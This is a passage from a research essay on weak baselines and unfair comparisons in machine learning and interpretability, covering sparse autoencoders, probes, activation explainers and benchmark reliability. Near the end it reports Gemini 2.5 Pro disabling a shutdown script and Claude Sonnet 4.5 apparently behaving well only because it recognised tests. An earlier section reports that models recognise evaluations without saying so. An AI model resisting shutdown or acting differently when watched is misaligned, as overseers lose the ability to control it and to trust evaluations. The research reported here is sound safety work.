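| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
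| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when the model told the truth and did slight harm when it did not. In the other two cases, RelP, the method behind the small neuron circuits, helped most. The plain gradient, one of the oldest tools for explaining classifiers, came second. SAE latents and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measures. RelP's scores depended mostly on whether the rule used a field, while the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which field it was. Scores from SAE latents identified the fields in the rule no better than chance.

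Internal access helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples and no true explanation to rely on, RelP added about 10 points.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that used no model internals and predicted each new answer by a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 77.1 percent for models without explanations and 78.5 percent for those with false ones, the latter level with RelP. A real auditor would not know that the hidden rule was a decision tree, but part of RelP's lead in the table must still come from the language model's limited ability to infer a rule from examples. RelP kept a clearer advantage in naming the right fields. On models without explanations, it scored 78.4, compared with 68.0 for the voting trees and 61.6 for the language model alone.

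### How soon the comparisons came

The main comparisons of SAEs with probes and prompting came well over a year after the 2023 papers. Activation explainers were compared with simple baselines sooner. LatentQA was compared with the text-only baseline nine months after its release. Karvonen and colleagues included black-box baselines in the first paper on activation oracles, and AuditBench followed two months later. Some people worked on both the tools and the tests. Samuel Marks, for example, helped supervise the work on activation oracles and is also an author of AuditBench and the NLA paper.

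No activation explainer has yet become a default as SAEs did, so none has become standard prematurely. NLAs come closest to doing so. Anthropic used them in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before publishing the method in May 2026, along with trained NLAs for several open models.

One use of NLAs in audits was to estimate how often a model recognizes a test without saying so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, NLA explanations suggested this for 26 percent of the problems, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. But some of the explanations named the benchmark, and a language model that only read the problem might recognize the benchmark too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model with the full input would probably score highly on the tests they used to track NLA training.

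Their best evidence against text inversion is a steering experiment. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, the NLA measure moved in the same direction, even though the prompts had not changed. They also mention a simpler alternative, asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation, but argue that the model might answer dishonestly or work out something it had not considered earlier. Those are good reasons to want a second method, but the two methods still need to be compared directly.

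## What the cases share and where they differ

The table shows when researchers adopted each method and when somebody first tested it fairly. The adoption dates are approximate because methods become defaults gradually. The first fair test of probes used a random control rather than a comparison with a simpler method.

| Method | What researchers hoped for | Wide use | First fair test | Result | Later course |
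|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural recommenders such as NCF | More accurate rankings | 2017 to 2019 | 2019 | Tuned older methods usually did as well or better | Newer neural models had similar problems |
| Transformers for long-range forecasting | Finding distant patterns | 2021 | 2022 | Linear models usually won | Later Transformers drew level or moved ahead |
| Neural networks for tables | Beating tree ensembles | Not before the test | 2022 | Trees were more accurate | Pretrained networks overtook trees on smaller tables |
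| Deep models of altered cells | Predicting untried experiments | About 2023 | 2025 | No better than simple baselines | Mixed; some gains with more data and other metrics |
| Probes | Showing what a network has learned | By 2018 | 2018 | Untrained networks scored almost as high | Controls became routine |
| Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients | Marking the pixels that matter | By 2018 | 2018 | Often no better than random choice or an edge detector | Still in use, sometimes with controls |
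| Synthesized images | Showing what a unit responds to | After 2017 | 2020 | Photographs worked as well or better | Useful where nobody has the right photographs |
| SAEs, for finding describable directions | Readable concepts | 2024 | 2023 | Ahead of PCA; less certain against ICA | A repaired ICA rivalled them on some other tests |
| SAEs, for known concepts | Detection and steering | 2024 | 2025 | Probes and prompts did better | Better choice of latents narrowed the steering gap |
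| Activation explainers | Descriptions in words | Not yet | 2025 | Mixed | Some use in safety audits |

Neural recommenders, the first forecasting Transformers, the two saliency methods, synthesized images and SAEs for known concepts all came into wide use before anyone tested them fairly. When researchers did, simpler methods performed at least as well. The same may be true of the cell models, depending on the metric. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the delay, since many of the tests needed little more than a linear model, some photographs or a written prompt.

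### Weak baselines across a whole field

A few cases can't show how common the problem is. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) measures how common it is in one field, the use of neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Standard numerical solvers already do this, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the two kinds of solver on speed or the amount of computation needed, and 76 of these reported that the neural network did better.

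McGreivy and Hakim counted a comparison as fair if the solvers had either equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard solver was an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because a standard solver can also trade accuracy for speed. On a two-dimensional grid, for example, using a quarter as many points along each side leaves a sixteenth as many points to update and often allows time steps four times as long, so the solver runs about 64 times as fast. A neural network that is 64 times as fast as the fine grid but only as accurate as the coarse one therefore has no advantage over the standard solver.

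Of the 76 articles, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of them with a stronger baseline, and in seven the standard solver did better. One heavily cited method had been 24 times faster than its original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. Another was still faster, but by 7 times instead of 1,000.

The 79 percent therefore measures how often comparisons were unfair, not how often claims were false. The reruns favoured well-known articles on simple problems, so the seven-in-ten result may not hold for the rest. McGreivy and Hakim also relied on their own judgment of the baselines, though they counted an article's comparison as fair when they were unsure. Their search ended in April 2023 and left out weather and climate models.

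Weak baselines also appear in research that doesn't use neural networks. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers 109 papers on document search that used the same test collection from a 2004 competition. In 36 of them, the baseline was worse than the median competition entry. These included 8 of the 18 neural papers and 28 of the other 91. The best score came from 2009, and results showed no clear upward trend over 14 years, although each paper could report an improvement on its own baseline.

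### Scores that improve when the task does not

Researchers often compare methods on a proxy metric because the real task takes too long to test. Newer SAE designs kept lowering reconstruction error, but that error remained only weakly related to performance on practical tasks. Similarly, in language-model training, Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers can swap rank late in training, as the learning rate falls, so researchers who compare them partway through can pick the wrong one.

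A benchmark can also test less than its name suggests. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a study of a "reading comprehension" dataset built from news articles. A single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions, and only 2 percent required several sentences. Simpler networks and linear classifiers did better on it than the complicated models developed for the task.

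Such benchmarks can last because researchers in a field choose them collectively. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that social and political pressures influence which ones become standard.

### Unequal tuning in language-model research

Recent work on LoRA, the common fine-tuning method, shows how a fixed setting can favour the newer method. LoRA leaves a layer's weights W unchanged and adds two small trainable matrices, A and B:

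h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here r, the rank, sets the size of the added matrices, and α scales their effect. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA and reported large gains. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on these variants. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. When Lee and colleagues tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves, the best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2 percent of each other.

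The reason lies partly in how training begins. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so A has no effect on the output and its gradient is zero. Some variants start from different values and learn faster at first. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that one of them, LoRA-GA, has initial gradients about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's. At a very low learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.1 on a set of school mathematics problems and plain LoRA scored 52.8. A paper that tested both methods only at that rate would report a gain of 11 points, even though plain LoRA could have made up most of the difference at a higher rate.

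Random variation can create a gain as well. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested small models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. If a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each one correctly, the standard deviation of its score is

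√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces this to under 3 points, but many papers report a single run. For models built on one small version of DeepSeek-R1, the reported improvements fell within the range that the original model covered by chance. Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and gains from supervised fine-tuning held up well.

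### Tools that cost the next user almost nothing

Shared software can spread a method faster than evidence about it. Anyone can download the SAEs in Gemma Scope for free, but a researcher who wants to compare them with a strong baseline still has to build and tune one. That work would help everyone considering SAEs, but the researcher has to do all of it, so each user can easily leave it to somebody else.

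Software can spread weak baselines in the same way. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) discusses BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. Other researchers had found that four systems claiming to use BM25 differed substantially in quality, so someone who downloads a program labeled BM25 may get a poor version of it. The early comparison of SAEs with ICA had a similar weakness because it relied on a general-purpose ICA program.

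### Rewards for winning

Researchers also have an incentive not to tune their baselines because, as Lin points out, a better baseline only makes the new method's win smaller. Lin suspects confirmation bias, not dishonesty, and agrees with Sculley and colleagues that machine learning's publication culture "emphasizes wins". In one neural search paper that Lin examined, the best model had an average precision of 0.272, against 0.238 for the paper's own BM25 baseline. Lin's tuned BM25 scored 0.253, and adding a well-established technique that expands the query with related words raised it to 0.299.

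Lipton and Steinhardt offer several explanations, which they call speculative, for why reviewers accept such papers. The field has grown quickly since about 2012, leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each submission, and less experienced ones may be more likely to insist on a new architecture. Journalists and investors add pressure, since press coverage can help a start-up raise money. In an earlier series of papers on LSTMs, researchers credited new architectures with gains that came from better tuning, and a plain LSTM did best when it was tuned equally well.

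McGreivy and Hakim estimated how often researchers leave out unfavourable speed comparisons. They looked at physics-informed neural networks, another approach to fluid equations, which specialists know are much slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of 60 articles on these networks mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles that reported beating standard solvers. Some of the difference may be innocent, because physics-informed networks have other uses. But only 7 of the 60 mentioned relative speed or computing requirements anywhere in the text, so a reader who relied on published comparisons would get too favourable a view of the field.

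### How interpretability differs

Researchers can test a recommender system by hiding some of the choices people made and checking whether it predicts them. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to check against, so interpretability researchers build test cases with known answers, such as planted triggers and secret words. A tool that works on these cases may not work on an unaltered network.

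Researchers also often want to understand a network, and a baseline with a higher score may not help with that. A linear probe can detect harmful requests more accurately than an SAE without showing how the model represents harm. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, two prominent interpretability researchers, have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed metrics. This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs to explore, but it doesn't cover claims that they are good for steering or detection, which researchers can test in the ordinary way. Without shared tests, a little-known group also has more difficulty showing that its method is better than a famous one.

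A few companies have unusual influence in interpretability because they have the largest models and can afford to train SAEs on them. Anthropic's demonstrations helped make SAEs popular, and Google DeepMind supplied ready-made tools. That influence can also speed up a correction. DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs about seven months after releasing Gemma Scope, and many researchers took notice. In recommender research, where no single group has that much authority, replications were still finding the same faults six years after the first major critique.

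### Successes that nobody writes about

All of this evidence has a selection problem. People remember cases where a simple method unexpectedly wins, and researchers have little reason to publish another paper confirming that a popular method works. Suppose a field adopts 100 complex methods early, and 30 turn out to be no better than a simple one. Researchers publish comparisons for 20 of those 30, but for only 7 of the 70 that are better. Someone searching the literature would find that the complex method failed in 20 of 27 comparisons, or 74 percent, when the true failure rate is 30 percent.

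A better estimate needs a sample that researchers choose before they know the results. Ellington and colleagues did this for 36 prediction tasks from recent papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper had introduced a deep-learning method, and a language model wrote a baseline for it. They measured the baseline's strength as

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

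where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If the trivial rule scores 0.50, the deep model 0.90 and the baseline 0.88, the strength is 0.95.

The median was 0.955, and in 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the deep model. The deep model won the other 24, though often by little. In six tasks, the baseline recovered less than half of the deep model's advantage. Some of the baselines were not very simple, since 47 of the 157 working programs used a deep-learning library. The language model could also read the published score for most tasks, which gave it a target. These methods were newly published, so we can't infer from the result how often a method fails after a whole field has adopted it.

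### When early adopters were right

Image recognition is the best-known success. The 2012 paper that made deep networks popular for classifying ImageNet photographs combined several techniques without testing them separately, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that waiting for those tests may not have been worth it, because the results were so strong and the experiments so demanding. But the people who adopted deep networks did have a fair comparison, because the network had won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin against entries that rival teams had tuned themselves.

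Document search is a better example of a gamble that succeeded. In 2018 there was little evidence that neural networks improved search without records of users' clicks. Yang and colleagues added five neural models to a strong baseline, and only one improved it significantly. Then researchers began using BERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. Lin withdrew the criticism a year later in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), written for the journal's December 2019 issue. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) credits pretrained Transformers with a "paradigm shift". Researchers who had bet on neural networks were right about the general approach, even though most of the models in Yang's test had added little.

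A good method can also fail a fair test if the test is too small. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studied Canon layers, short convolutions that combine information from neighbouring tokens. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was smaller than the variation between random seeds, even with careful tuning. When models of up to 8 billion parameters were trained on at least ten times as much data, Canon layers added 1.3 to 2.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By contrast, the advantage of the new optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested shrank as models grew.

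A method can also be worth working on before it beats the baseline. Lin gives the example of a statistical approach to document search from the 1990s, which at first was not clearly better than BM25 but gave researchers new ways to think about the problem. Lin did not object to neural search papers in which researchers offered insight and admitted that their models still trailed the best existing methods.

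## How a field can choose its default methods

Choosing a default method involves deciding what to research, what to try first on a new problem, and what evidence to require of a paper. People often treat these as one decision. A method can be worth researching before it is worth trying first, as neural document search was in 2018. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be in a similar position now. A company that wants to detect harmful requests should start with a linear probe, whatever it thinks of SAE research.

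The evidence a field should require from a paper depends on what the paper claims. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues distinguish papers that contribute a method from papers that contribute an understanding of some behaviour. They consider baselines crucial for the first kind. They judge the second kind mainly by whether the explanation leads to non-trivial predictions that come true. By this standard, a paper on how a model plans a rhyme doesn't have to show that its tool beats a probe, unless it also recommends the tool.

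### Rules for fair comparisons

Equal tuning budgets would have prevented much of the false progress with optimizers and LoRA variants. But researchers have to decide whether to equalize the number of trials or the computing time. Equal trials favour the method whose trials take longer, as they did with neural networks for tabular data, and equal computing time favours the faster method. Reporting scores at several budgets avoids the choice. Tuning also can't make up for a missing baseline, as the comparison of CVAE with CDL showed.

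Another proposal is to measure what a tool adds to an existing toolkit, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with SAE probes. This is closer to what practitioners need to know, because a tool that does worse on average can still be worth having if it does better on some tasks and they can tell which ones from the validation data. However, the result depends on how good the existing toolkit is, as the same paper's test of SAE probes on whole texts showed.

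Random controls are a reasonable minimum requirement, but the compute they need varies. For a probe, a researcher only has to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues offer their three frozen variants as a minimal check on new designs. They trained at five sparsity levels, with about 12 GPU-hours per SAE, so testing one design takes about 60 GPU-hours and the controls add about 180. Running the controls at a single sparsity level would reduce that addition to about 36 GPU-hours.

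Zhong and colleagues want every white-box auditing method compared with a black-box baseline that uses the same queries, because an apparent gain may otherwise come from better queries. Comparisons can also be unfair to white-box tools, as the uneven choice of prompts in AuditBench shows. Even with the same queries, an SAE takes extra work because it has to be trained before it can be used.

### When a large one-off cost pays

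If papers report cost along with performance, readers can work out when a tool pays for itself. Let F be the one-off cost of the tool, p the cost of a probe's labels for one task, t the cost of the labels that the tool still needs, and e the cost of any extra mistakes it makes. The tool breaks even after

N = F / (p − t − e)

tasks, as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. Otherwise it never does.

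Suppose a set of SAEs for a new model costs $300,000, which is within Potts's estimate for training Gemma Scope again. A probe needs 1,000 labels per task at $1 each, while the SAEs need only 400 to be equally accurate. The SAEs then save $600 per task and break even after 500 tasks. If they were instead less accurate than the probe, and their extra mistakes cost $500 per task, they would save only $100 per task and break even after 3,000 tasks.

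Now suppose no labels exist because the goal is to discover which concept matters. Nobody can train a probe without labels, so SAEs need a different baseline. Say SAEs lead to a useful finding in 30 percent of datasets, a finding is worth $10,000, and checking the hypotheses costs $500 per dataset. Compared with doing nothing, SAEs are worth 0.3 × 10,000 − 500 = $2,500 per dataset. But if prompting a language model or running ICA would succeed 20 percent of the time with the same checking costs, the SAEs' advantage is only 0.1 × 10,000 = $1,000 per dataset, before counting any difference in the cost of running the methods.

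| Situation | Advantage per task or dataset | Number needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Labels available, equal accuracy | $600 | 500 |
| Labels available, SAEs make costlier mistakes | $100 | 3,000 |
| No labels, no alternative | $2,500 | 120 |
| No labels, a cheap alternative exists | $1,000 | 300 |

All of these figures except the training cost are invented, and the first row probably overstates the savings from SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found little or no average benefit from adding SAE probes even when labels were very scarce, so the saving of 600 labels may not exist. Labels are also getting cheaper as language models take over labeling. At 10 cents per label, the SAE in the first row would need 5,000 tasks to break even.

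F is close to zero for someone who downloads a finished SAE, so any advantage is enough to justify using it. Each user can therefore be right to try Gemma Scope even if their combined benefit never covers its cost. Whoever pays for training also has to recover the cost before people move on to another model, which will need new SAEs.

### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark can save each team from building its own baselines. AxBench did this for steering. SAEs did poorly on it, which gave their supporters something specific to improve. SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of interpretability tools. Part of its test data is private, so teams have to upload their results to a public leaderboard and can't tune their methods on the final test.

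One half of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. It uses the same measure of faithfulness as the study of neuron circuits, but instead of picking one circuit size, it combines the results for many sizes:

error = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections. The best possible score is zero. On the language models, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, and the best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.18. One published method, information flow routes, did worse than random circuits in three of 11 combinations of model and task. Without random circuits for comparison, those scores would have been hard to interpret.

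The other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher finds the part of the activation that stores the carried digit and replaces it with its value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the expected answer.

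The strongest method was distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap from examples. If b is the original activation and s is the one from the other sum, the edited activation is

b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where the rows of R are the learned directions, all perpendicular to one another. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues kept the components fixed and trained a selector to choose which ones to swap.

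Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored lower than plain coordinates of the activation in all 16 comparisons. For instance, the scores on Gemma 2 2B were 76 for alignment search, 64 for PCA, 63 for plain coordinates and 54 for SAE latents when the variable was the position of the right answer in a school science question. SAEs did slightly better than PCA on facts about cities. These tests again use a known concept, and SAEs have usually done badly on such tests. Alignment search trains directly on the score that the benchmark measures, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for methods that learn their components without labels. They did not tune any of the methods in this half exhaustively, so the ranking could change.

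Few teams have used the benchmark to challenge these results. A 2025 competition based on MIB drew three teams for circuits and one for variables (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The team working on variables made significant gains with nonlinear methods. Some of the gains on circuits were small because there was little error left to remove. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a combination of four methods lowered the error for one small model from 0.05 to 0.04.

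### Testing the benchmark

A benchmark can also mislead everyone who uses it. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every measure in SAEBench to be reproducible, but a test that gives the same score every time with one random seed can give a different score with another. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the seed. Two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores before the difference is reliable.

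| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, some published differences are too small to trust from a single run. In single-latent probing on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE scored 0.03 higher than the frozen decoder, below the threshold of 0.035. The gap of 0.08 on the later layer is well above the threshold.

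Chanin also tested SAEs at many points during training. When the perturbation test removed 500 latents, its scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. A related test, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier, had the same fault. When this second test removed many latents on artificial data with known features, its scores fell as the SAEs got better. Chanin recommends using neither test. This weakens part of the case for ICA, because Liu and Han's repaired version of ICA did best on the perturbation test. ICA's results in sparse probing are more reliable.

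The remaining tests often failed to distinguish SAEs that were only slightly different. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable practical test was the 113-dataset version of sparse probing from Kantamneni and colleagues' critical study.

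### Baselines written by a language model

All of these rules require somebody to build good baselines, and researchers have little reason to build them for a rival method. In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build the baselines instead. For each of their 36 tasks, Claude Opus 5 received the data and the measure of success, and wrote a program to make the predictions. The program had 30 minutes to run on an ordinary processor and could not use pretrained weights. The model had no access to the test answers.

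They ran five attempts per task, and 157 of the 180 attempts produced a score. The mean strength, where 1 means matching the deep model, was 0.86. This was lower than the median because a few baselines did badly. Counting failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 0.80. More than half of the successful programs used boosted trees.

On a separate set of nine tasks, the researchers varied what the model was given. With the paper's text and all the data, the median strength was 0.88. Removing the text lowered it only to about 0.82, while removing the training data lowered it to 0.17. The model was therefore mostly learning from the data rather than recalling or copying the published method. Letting it revise its program for five hours raised the mean on these tasks from 0.88 to 0.96, but with so few tasks the gain was not statistically significant. In two of the long runs, the model also used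 published scores to estimate its own performance.

If such a baseline, a program written in one attempt, matches a new deep model, the paper's claim needs a closer look. A reviewer could learn less from a loss, because a specialist might still write a better program. The comparison also uses the deep model's published score, so it can't reveal a mistake in how the original researchers measured that score.

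Running time would not be an obstacle. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, received 19,525 submissions in 2026, and one 30-minute run for each would take under 10,000 processor hours. Preparing the data for each task would take much more work. The study also covered only prediction tasks with known answers. A language model could probably write a probe for harmful requests in the same way, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a good explanation of a network.

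### Whether a young field needs metrics

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is ready for fixed measures. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), point out that biologists discovered cells by looking at them and took many decades to develop tools such as white blood cell counts. They worry that researchers will carefully measure something without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, summary statistics made a new way of training sparse dictionaries look promising until they inspected the features.

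"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Its main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. The essay accepts that people easily fool themselves with qualitative work, and that the structure in a striking saliency map may come from the image instead of the network.

Chanin's results support their warning about metrics. But researchers looking for structure still need controls to rule out other sources of it. For example, latents from randomized transformers are often easy to describe. A tool that finds real structure may still not be the best choice, as the tests of synthesized images against photographs showed.

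Potts shares the concern that benchmarks can keep people refining old ideas, but he argues that newcomers are worse off without them, because prominent groups get attention whatever they do and everyone else has to justify every assumption. He would rather researchers created new benchmarks often, and notes that AxBench took only a few months and a small budget. The history of SAEs only partly supports his argument, since by his own account critical results had little influence until prominent insiders agreed.

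Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to measure progress on concrete tasks that stand in for a larger goal, and to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. They say they learned little about the value of SAEs in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, when they were improving reconstruction, and far more once they tried SAEs on tasks.

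In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Nanda and colleagues consider it unlikely, but worth checking, that the direction also contained something that caused the bad behaviour.

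Nanda and colleagues recognize that tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that detects only explicit plans to lie could do well on a test and miss real deception. They describe a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that mostly explores freely and uses tasks only to confirm what it finds. On one project, the team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction associated with the model's assistant persona. Nanda and colleagues think most researchers should limit such exploration to about two weeks before reviewing it, partly because Lindsey's team has unusually early access to new models.

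In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their discoveries would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had tried. Rohin Shah, whom Nanda and colleagues thank for discussions, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both could be right, since a field can fund some open-ended work without making the resulting methods its default. Another critic, in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, fears that comparisons with black-box baselines will favour methods that pass the test over those that produce understanding.

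A few days after the Google DeepMind post, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published the fullest defence of reverse engineering, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It compares understanding a network to using a debugger instead of adding print statements. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model. A reader added that simpler methods may ultimately achieve less, because training a model against a warning sign can teach it to hide the sign.

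The OpenAI researcher also disputes that such work lacks feedback. A 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The team's newer circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained the underlying models to be sparse, so these circuits don't yet show that anyone can simplify an existing model to the same degree.

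The researcher says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so people use weaker ones. Moving to a stricter test makes new results look less impressive, and the researcher wants the field to reward people who do it anyway. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, because it may lead to new tools and is more likely than other approaches to apply to future systems.
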